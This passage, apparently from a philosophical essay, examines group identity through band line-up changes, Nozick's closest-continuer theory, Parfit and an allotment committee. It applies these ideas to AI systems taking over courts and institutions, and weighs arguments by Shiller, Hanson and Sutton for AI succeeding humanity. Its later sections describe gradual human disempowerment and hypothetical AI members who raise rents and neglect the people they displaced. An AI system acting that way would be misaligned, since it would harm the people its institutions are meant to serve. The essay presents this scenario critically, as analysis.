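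Replacing a group's members one by one differs from removing grains from a heap. A sceptic might still use the paradox of the heap against Simmel's row of letters, since both reach a surprising result by small steps. But a heap shrinks with every grain removed, whereas the committee that elects Dee in Ann's place has as many members as before and can do just as much. Only someone who already thinks the original members are essential will believe that the committee is dwindling.

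### Two sets of Sugababes

The British girl group Sugababes changed its members in the same pattern as the allotment committee. It formed in London in 1998 with Mutya Buena, Keisha Buchanan and Siobhán Donaghy. Heidi Range replaced Donaghy in 2001, Amelle Berrabah replaced Buena in 2005, and Jade Ewen replaced Buchanan in 2009. Two of the three members stayed at each change, but after the 2009 change none of the founders remained.

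The new trio released an album in 2010, after re-recording it to remove Buchanan's voice. Buena insisted that the Sugababes had ended and applied for the European rights to the name, but obtained them only for paper and cardboard goods such as gift wrap. In 2012 the three founders announced that they had reunited as Mutya Keisha Siobhán. They won back the old name in 2019, and in 2022 they reissued their 2013 single "Flatline" as a Sugababes record. They plan to release another album in February 2027. It will be the ninth Sugababes album by the usual count, which includes the 2010 album, on which none of the founders sings.

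All six of the Sugababes' number-one singles in Britain date from after Range joined, so anyone who says the founders were the real Sugababes all along has to say that the Sugababes never had a number one there.

The presence of living founders may affect our judgement more than the turnover does. *Progressive Rock and the Ship of Theseus* mentions two bands, Gong and Tangerine Dream, that write and release new music with no original members. Gong's founders died in 2015 and 2016, and Tangerine Dream's founder died in 2015, so none of them can form a rival band. Someone who accepts today's Gong but rejects the Sugababes of 2010 must be objecting to something besides the loss of the original members.

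Owning the name doesn't settle which group continues the band either. Smithsonian Magazine describes a time when former bandmates Mike Love and Brian Wilson were touring separately, and Love could call his show the Beach Boys but Wilson could not, because Love had the legal rights to the name. The magazine argues that fans should side with Wilson, the band's chief songwriter. A legal right determines who may sell tickets under a name, and one band can sell that right to another.

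On Lasagni's view, we should look at whatever set up the band's structure. The Sugababes' managers put the first trio together, and their management chose Berrabah as a replacement, which suggests that the arrangement never required particular singers. If so, the trio of 2010 was still the Sugababes. The founders' return is harder to describe. Perhaps the band ended in 2011 and another band later took its name, or perhaps it survived and in 2019 replaced all its members at once with its founders.

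### The closest continuer

The rebuilt Ship of Theseus raises the same difficulty. Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, compares three situations:

- The owners replace every plank and throw the old ones away. The repaired ship is clearly still Theseus's ship.
- Nobody replaces anything, but somebody takes the ship apart and later puts it back together. The reassembled ship is clearly Theseus's ship.
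- Both ships exist, as in Hobbes's puzzle. Noonan, like most people in the survey about the rowboat Drifter, leans towards the repaired one.

So the ship made of old planks seems to be Theseus's ship when it has no rival, but not when it has one. In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a theory that allows for this. In its simplest version, the persistence condition is roughly:

A later thing is the same as an earlier thing if and only if it continues the earlier thing closely enough, and more closely than anything else does.

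One thing continues another if its features developed from the other's. If two things continue the original equally well, the original no longer exists.

Nozick held that which features count most depends on the kind of thing in question. Someone who thinks a band is its members will therefore give the members most weight, while someone who thinks roles hold it together will care more about who took over from whom. His theory adds a rule for cases in which an account of groups allows two candidates, but it can't replace that account.

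A more complicated version favours continuers that last longer. Range, Berrabah and Ewen released their last single in 2011, while the founders are still performing in 2026. The founders' longer career might make them the closest continuer of the original band. In that case, something that happened in 2026 would help determine who the Sugababes were in 2010, which is hard to believe.

Nozick also applied the theory to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. He imagines that it had twenty members and that three of them went on meeting in Istanbul. In 1943 the three hear that all the others are dead and declare that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others reached the United States and have been meeting there. They admit that the Vienna Circle is in America and that they are only its Istanbul branch.

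The story is believable, but on Nozick's theory the identity of the group in Istanbul depends on who is alive in America. Noonan rejects this, defending the principle that whether a later thing is the same as an earlier one depends only on those two things and how they are related. On Nozick's theory, he argues, a new group began in Istanbul or on the way there because the nine survived in America. If they had died, no new group would have begun, even though everything in Istanbul would have happened in exactly the same way. Noonan finds this absurd. In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Marc Slors (2004) defends Nozick's theory of persons, arguing that it solves a problem that we can't solve by considering only facts internal to the person.

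Noonan's alternative is that every close enough line of continuity is the history of something, so two groups shared the years in Vienna and separated later. The philosophers in Istanbul were mistaken about which group had the better claim to the name. This view avoids making what exists depend on distant events, but it implies that two circles were meeting in the same room in Vienna without anyone knowing.

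Nozick's theory is probably easier to accept for groups than for ships. People already create groups from a distance. For example, a vote in a capital city can establish a new council for a town where nothing else has changed. But no one voted on the Vienna Circle, so Nozick still has to explain why survival in America should have the same effect. Perhaps the members shared an unspoken rule that the circle was wherever most of its survivors met. If they did, this rule made the Americans relevant, and Noonan's objection is much weaker.

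The theories also differ about an even split. Suppose the allotment committee grows to six members, who quarrel and divide into two committees of three with equal claims. On Nozick's theory, the old committee has ended, so the landlord must show that its debt passed to at least one of the new ones. On Noonan's theory, two committees already existed when the lease was signed, and both signed it with a single signature. Neither result is very natural, but the landlord can bill someone under either theory.

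### A club that stops meeting

A group can also become inactive without having a rival. Parfit imagines a club that holds regular meetings for several years and then stops. Some years later, a few of its members form a club with the same name and rules. They may have reconvened the old club or founded another one exactly like it. The old club's rules might settle this if they included a procedure for reviving it or a ban on doing so. But Parfit supposes that there is no such rule or relevant law, and that the people involved wouldn't give an answer if asked.

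He calls the question empty and concludes that "This is the same club" is neither true nor false. A club's existence just involves people meeting under certain rules, so if we know who met, when and how, there is nothing left to find out. The two answers are different descriptions of the same events, and we can decide to use one of them without discovering anything.

Parfit says much the same about nations. Parfit (1973) gives the Norman Conquest as a case where continuity of people and political system weakened, so it may be unclear whether a nation survived. Parfit (1982) adds continuity of territory and culture. All of these come in degrees, and he thinks that once we know how far each of them held, there is nothing more to find out about whether the nation survived.

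His conclusion about the club is convincing, but partly because his example leaves out everything that usually settles such questions. The Catholic Church has its rule about a hundred years of inactivity. The allotment committee has a landlord, and a court could decide whether the lease still binds it. Informal groups are more likely to raise empty questions, though even with them there may be something left to discover. In 2013 Jade Ewen said that the Sugababes had fizzled out about two years earlier, but in January 2014 Heidi Range said that they were only taking a break. Whether a band is taking a break or has ended depends partly on whether its members mean to return. In 2020 Range said that they had accepted in 2011 that it wouldn't be fair to carry on, a further fact that someone who knew only the dates of their concerts would have missed.

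Noonan argues that if it is indeterminate whether an earlier thing is a later one, the names involved could refer to more than one thing. On this account, "the club" might refer to something that ended when the meetings stopped, or to something with a gap in the middle, and nobody ever chose between them. This fits the view that groups are sums of stages, because a sum can have stages in 1990 and 2000 and none in between.

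Those who think a group exists only while it has a working structure have more trouble with a revived club, because it would have to exist, stop existing and exist again. Norm theorists can say that the club existed the whole time if its rules stayed in force and its money stayed in the bank. For Gilbert, it may matter whether the members released each other from their commitment. If they merely got out of the habit of coming, they may not have done so.

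### Humans outside the institutions

If AI runs the institutions while humans live on outside them, the result has the form of a split. The courts, banks and governments are like the repaired ship, with AI in the positions humans held, and the humans are like the old planks. Unlike planks, the humans can object and could set up their own courts and banks.

The way AI systems take over an institution's posts will affect the case for calling it the same institution. Suppose a court has 100 clerks, and one AI system works beside the human ones for five years. Then all the humans retire on the same day, the system takes one post, and 99 copies of it take the others. By Simmel's standard this change is nearly as abrupt as possible, because 99 of the 100 clerks are new. But every copy has what the first system learned from the human clerks, so if overlap matters only because it lets old members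 teach new ones, the court has lost very little.

Usually only one group will claim to be a particular court. The AI judges will have its cases, records and powers, and the former judges will have left. But if the former judges set up a rival court and claim it is the original, they are like Ann, Bo and Cy in the kitchen. Their claim is weak as long as the AI judges took over under the old rules.

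Humanity as a species doesn't split here, because the AI systems aren't candidates to continue it. Our civilisation may have two candidates, since the AI-run institutions continue its laws and records while the people in the towns continue its families, songs and jokes. On Nozick's theory, the institutions might be our civilisation if humans had died out, because they would be the only candidate, as today's Gong is the only band with a claim to be Gong. If humans were alive, their towns might continue the civilisation more closely, and the institutions would be only an offshoot. This difference could hold even if the courts heard the same cases in the same way in both futures.

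That result would be absurd for a court but less so for a civilisation, which has always included both kinds of activity and could lose its unity if they separated. Noonan would say instead that two civilisations had shared a history until the split. If all sides knew exactly which laws, languages and customs had continued, and no accepted rule settled the matter, Parfit could say that "Which one is ours?" was an empty question. There would still be real questions about who owned the land and whose judgments the police enforced.

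Humans might later regain their posts as judges, as the founders of the Sugababes regained their name. If the courts had kept sitting under their old rules in the meantime, only their human membership would have been interrupted. The new human judges would be joining existing courts rather than reviving them, though they might describe this as the return of the old courts after a long interruption.

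## Whether the survival of the group is what matters

We could be sure that a court will still exist in a hundred years without knowing whether that is good, because the court might be fair or cruel and its judges might be human or artificial. Some arguments about handing the world over to AI systems don't depend on whether humanity would continue, though people in this debate often talk as if that were the main question. We can test an argument by replacing the AI systems in it with intelligent aliens who have never had anything to do with us. If the argument works equally well for the aliens, it depends only on what the newcomers are like. Otherwise it depends on some link between the AI systems and us.

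### Making way for better lives

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should eventually let artificial creatures take our place. He assumes that we will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults, such as cruelty and the decline that comes with age. His argument is roughly this:

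1. We should make the lives of later generations much better when this would cost us relatively little, even if different individuals would then exist.
2. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and make more efficient use of the same land, energy and materials.
3. Letting them replace us could cost us comparatively little.
4. So we should let humanity die out and leave our resources to them.

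The replacement Shiller proposes would not involve force or suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be smaller than the last. He would accept keeping a few small human communities for diversity. He leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or just a decent thing to do.

Shiller supports step 1 with a principle that many people accept about the climate, that it is wrong to heat the planet for our own profit even if the people who suffer would never have been born had we acted differently. He thinks that if we shouldn't make future lives much worse for a small gain, it is hard to explain why we shouldn't make them much better for a small sacrifice.

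But people who accept the climate principle may be thinking of later generations of their own group. Artificial creatures are a future generation of humanity only if humanity can include them, and Shiller doesn't rely on that, since he calls the outcome our extinction. His argument depends only on the successors' worth, so it seems to apply equally to aliens who would be happier here than we are. Many people will find it much harder to accept once they notice this. Shiller allows that sceptics may take the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

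### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a more comforting picture in *Mind Children* (1988), in which intelligent machines are our offspring and outgrow us as children outgrow their parents. The Guardian used the same phrase in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), which begins with a dinner party in Silicon Valley. According to one guest, the host said that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead.

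If people survive being uploaded to computers, uploading would leave humanity with the same members in new bodies. Mind children, meaning AI systems that were never human beings, would be new members, if they were members at all.

The economist Robin Hanson takes the idea of descent literally. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. In his view, AI systems are our descendants because they will pass on these genes: we are now giving them a tendency to value laughter, friendship, law and democracy, and they will tend to give it to the systems they build. Hanson thinks fighting these descendants is an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favours creatures that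 favour their descendants, even very strange ones.

Hanson contrasts AI systems with competing aliens, so his argument depends on a link between those systems and us. It requires humanity to continue, at least as a line of cultural inheritance. But he defines "descendant" very broadly. If Dee teaches a neighbour's daughter to prune roses, the girl carries on one of Dee's habits without becoming her descendant.

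Even if we accept the definition, it isn't clear why we should want what natural selection favours. It also favours a man who fathers forty children and neglects them all, provided enough of them survive. The better reason to welcome Hanson's AI systems is that they would love, laugh and keep the law, which would be a reason to welcome aliens too. The description of Faggella's *Robin Hanson*, an interview for a series on worthy successors, gives more weight to adaptiveness, with Hanson warning that our world order is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. This may help to predict which culture will last, but a culture can last without being good to live in.

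Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on systems that learn by trial and error, thinks AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed present-day humans. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

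These reasons only support expecting succession. Sutton's reasons for wanting it concern the history of the universe, which he describes as one in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things now design other intelligent things. He thinks we should be proud of our part in this, but the story would be just as grand if aliens had designed them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he has also urged people to celebrate AI's achievements as symbolic extensions of our civilisation's progress. Even so, he doesn't need humanity to continue, since in his view, as he told Patel, we can choose whether to consider AI systems part of humanity.

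Patel answered that Nazis were human too, and that we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. That seems right, so even proof that AI systems belonged to humanity wouldn't be enough to recommend them. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, and said that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that succession will happen because nobody can organise humanity to prevent it, since some people would then have to live with a change they never agreed to.

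### Keeping a particular thing

Some people think human extinction would be terrible because so many happy lives could still lie ahead. As Mogensen notes, others think humanity itself is worth conserving. A large population of happy AI systems could satisfy those who only want more happy lives. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts this concern for happy lives with the view that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that sustaining humanity is the right response to that value.

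According to Finneron-Burns, Frick thinks humanity is special because of its capacities for complex language, moral reasoning, art and science, and its sense of history. AI systems might have these capacities too. That would satisfy Frick's argument if the capacities themselves are what should last, but not if they are the reason humanity should last. Similarly, a wood may be worth saving for its birdsong, but felling it and planting another with just as many birds wouldn't save it. Frick writes of cherishing and protecting humanity, which suggests that he wants humanity itself to last, not only its capacities.

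Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. We can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. This person treats the first statue as a mere vessel for beauty. On Shiller's argument, humanity is similarly a vessel for well-being that we should exchange for a better one.

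Shiller warns that attachment to our species resembles bias in favour of our own sex or race. The comparison doesn't seem fair to Cohen, because the bias he defends is in favour of particular valuable things, including those with no special connection to us. Once a valuable society of AI systems existed, the same bias would count against humans replacing it. The bias also isn't absolute, so a great enough improvement could outweigh it.

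One of Cohen's favourite examples was All Souls College in Oxford. Its fellows die, so conserving the college means finding new ones. Cohen's argument therefore allows complete turnover, but whether it allows AI fellows depends on whether All Souls could survive having them. For someone who values this particular college, the identity question seems to matter a good deal.

Nebel raises a difficulty by imagining that the same college, All Souls, admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. As long as the transformed college has some value of its own, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to preserve it as it is, and no reason to restore what it was. Likewise, if AI judges took over a good court, the principle would support keeping them, even though it supported keeping the human judges before the change. This should worry anyone who hopes the principle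 will help humans regain their places.

Nebel's own view is that we have reason to preserve things that are worth caring about for their own sake, when and because lasting is good for them. This works well for people, and Nebel thinks it can apply to friendships and ecosystems. It is less helpful with a court, because it is much easier to say what is good for a judge than for a court.

Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who judge actions only by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A replica of All Souls would then be worth less than the original. But historical significance would be one value among others, and enough happy artificial lives might outweigh it.

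### The people who come after us

Shiller's third step was that we could lose comparatively little by being replaced. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives a reason to doubt this. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after our own deaths. He asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live a normal life but an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. Many would also see less point in looking for a cure for cancer, although researchers now do this willingly without expecting to live to see one.

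In that case everyone you love who is still alive dies too. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than 25 years. No one has to die early, but people fall into apathy and despair. Scheffler thinks many of us would react similarly, losing confidence in the value of much that we do. By contrast, everyone now alive will be dead before long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. He infers that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

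Scheffler admits he is speculating. The despair might come from sudden disappointment, and people who had always known they were the last generation might not mind as much. He doubts this, and suspects they would lack confidence from the start.

Shiller says that the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. To test this, we can imagine that James's infertile world also contains AI systems that promise to keep the laboratories, courts and orchestras going. This would help some activities more than others. Cancer research would still be pointless once no humans were left to benefit from it. A mathematician might be content for AI systems to finish a proof, and a composer might be glad of an artificial audience that really listened.

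Traditions are a harder case. Scheffler describes them as practices for preserving what people value beyond a single lifetime or generation. He thinks people also take comfort in the survival of their nation or community because they can imagine themselves still at home in the future. The future then seems more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. AI members who knew the old songs and remembered the dead might provide some of this comfort. Ann might be pleased to hear that the allotment committee would always keep a plot for the village school, but only if there would still be children to use it.

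In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) gives reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity for wanting the chain of *human* generations to continue. Greaves explains in a review that the reasons of interest arise because the value of many of our activities depends on humanity's long survival. But in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) argues that attachment to humanity explains our concern more than a wish to contribute to its well-being does.

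This disagreement matters when the successors are AI systems. If people mainly need someone to benefit from their work, AI systems that can benefit might be enough. If Metz is right, people would have to be attached to the AI systems themselves, or to a group that included them. Someone who had worked beside such systems for forty years might well feel that attachment, but someone who had only read that they were "mind children" probably wouldn't.

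### Parfit on what matters in survival

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in a person's survival. He imagined that surgeons move each half of his brain into a different body, and that two people wake up with his memories and character. One person can't be two people, and neither has a better claim to be Parfit, so Parfit no longer exists. But if only one transplant had succeeded, he would have survived as the person who woke up. He thought a double success could hardly be as bad as death. In his view, what matters is that memories, intentions and character carry on, which usually happens only when the same person carries on.

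The argument extends to the allotment committee of six that divides into two committees of three. If three members had died in an accident, the other three would have continued the committee. Instead all six are alive, and on Nozick's theory the committee has ended. But it would be odd to mourn it, since the gardeners still have their plots and two sets of people now know how to look after them.

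Parfit, however, could name roughly one relation that matters to a person thinking about the future, whereas what matters about a group's future depends on whose interests are considered. The landlord wants someone who must pay the rent, the gardeners want someone to let the plots fairly, and the members may want to go on seeing each other. A split could satisfy the landlord and the gardeners and still make the members miserable.

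A committee also has no experiences to look forward to. When someone asks whether they will survive an operation, they want to know, among other things, whether they will ever wake up, a question that doesn't apply to a committee. If a committee's survival matters, this is probably because it matters to people, though Nebel would say that some things other than people are also worth caring about for their own sake.

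Cohen's view is the hardest test for the extension, because a person who values this particular college seems to care about identity. Suppose, though, that All Souls divided into two colleges, each with half the fellows and half the books. Its admirers would be sorry, but not as sorry as if it had burned down. They wouldn't feel much better if they became convinced that one of the two was the original. But a new college on the same plan, with no connection to the old one, would be little comfort. They care about a link with the past, and that link doesn't have to be identity.

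Parfit's claim therefore holds up fairly well when extended to groups, though it supports neither side in the dispute about AI successors. Even if an AI-run civilisation were numerically the same as ours, it might have lost the things we care about, and a different civilisation might have kept them. One thing people may care about is that humans take part, and full replacement would end that whichever theory of groups is correct.

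### Institutions that no longer need people

People also have interests that don't depend on what happens to their group. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even slow progress in AI could lead to catastrophe, because people could gradually lose their influence over the main systems of society. This could result from present trends and incentives, without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough.

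Institutions serve people partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. People who can withhold what an institution needs can bargain with it. If a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI companies come to pay 90% of all taxes, the same strike would directly threaten at most a tenth of its revenue.

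People can lose this power without anyone deciding that they should. A company replaces its accountants with cheaper software, and its rivals must do the same or charge more than it does. A ministry replaces its clerks to shorten its queues. Each change may be sensible, and the courts still sit and the trains still run. But the institutions have less and less reason to keep the people outside them content.

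*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how this could happen through employment. AI becomes good enough for widespread use, people lose the jobs that paid for their food and housing, and eventually they can't afford to live. No single system causes the harm, and nobody intends it. The paper suggests that managing the risk would largely involve controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met.

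People can have an income without working, so losing work need not ruin them. Norway has put much of its oil revenue into a public fund, whereas in Equatorial Guinea a small elite has grown rich from oil and much of the population has stayed poor. Both states could collect a great deal of money without taxing many workers, but Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil. This suggests that people should secure their share of the wealth that AI produces while institutions still depend on them.

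Sutton's remark that most people have never had much influence over states or atom bombs could also serve as a reply. This is true of individuals, but governments have often given in to strikes and mutinies by people who had no influence individually, and that shared power would disappear.

A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It finds that gradual scenarios all assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, since millions of people who had lost their jobs might strike, riot or elect a government that stopped the technology. But they could do this effectively only while institutions still needed their work or their votes. Kulveit and colleagues don't regard the outcome as inevitable either, and they call for research,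 regulation and international coordination to slow the growth of AI's influence and strengthen human influence.

### What a surviving group owes its former members

None of the persistence conditions for groups requires a group to treat anyone well. Suppose three AI systems properly replaced Dee, Eli and Fay on the allotment committee and raised the rents from £35 to £350. People from the city would pay that, but most of the villagers couldn't, and Dee, Eli and Fay would have nowhere to grow their beans. The systems would follow the rules, keep good minutes and pay the landlord on time, and the committee would be richer than ever. Because they would still run allotments, on most accounts this would be the committee that Ann chaired.

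The same could be true of a civilisation. Its laws, sciences and institutions might continue without a break while the humans who used to run them went hungry. It might even last longer by neglecting them, because AI systems don't need farmland. Finneron-Burns notes that a milder conflict already exists, since people may have to consume much less for humanity to last longer. She isn't sure whether the value of humanity could outweigh serious suffering among the people who make it up.

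The success of a group is also not always desirable. Nebel observes that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, and that this gives us no reason to want them to go well. A group can also end without harming anyone, as it would if Ann, Bo and Cy broke up their quiz team because they were tired of quizzes.

A group's survival can still be useful to its former members if it owes them something. Suppose Dee, Eli and Fay agreed to step down in return for free plots for life. If this was only a decision of the committee, the AI members can repeal it by a vote, just as Dee, Eli and Fay once repealed the old decision on rents. If it was a contract, the committee still owes them the plots, even though all its members are new. But the three former members would need a court to enforce it. If AI systems also run the courts, enforcement will depend on whether those courts are willing to rule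 for people whose work and taxes they no longer need.
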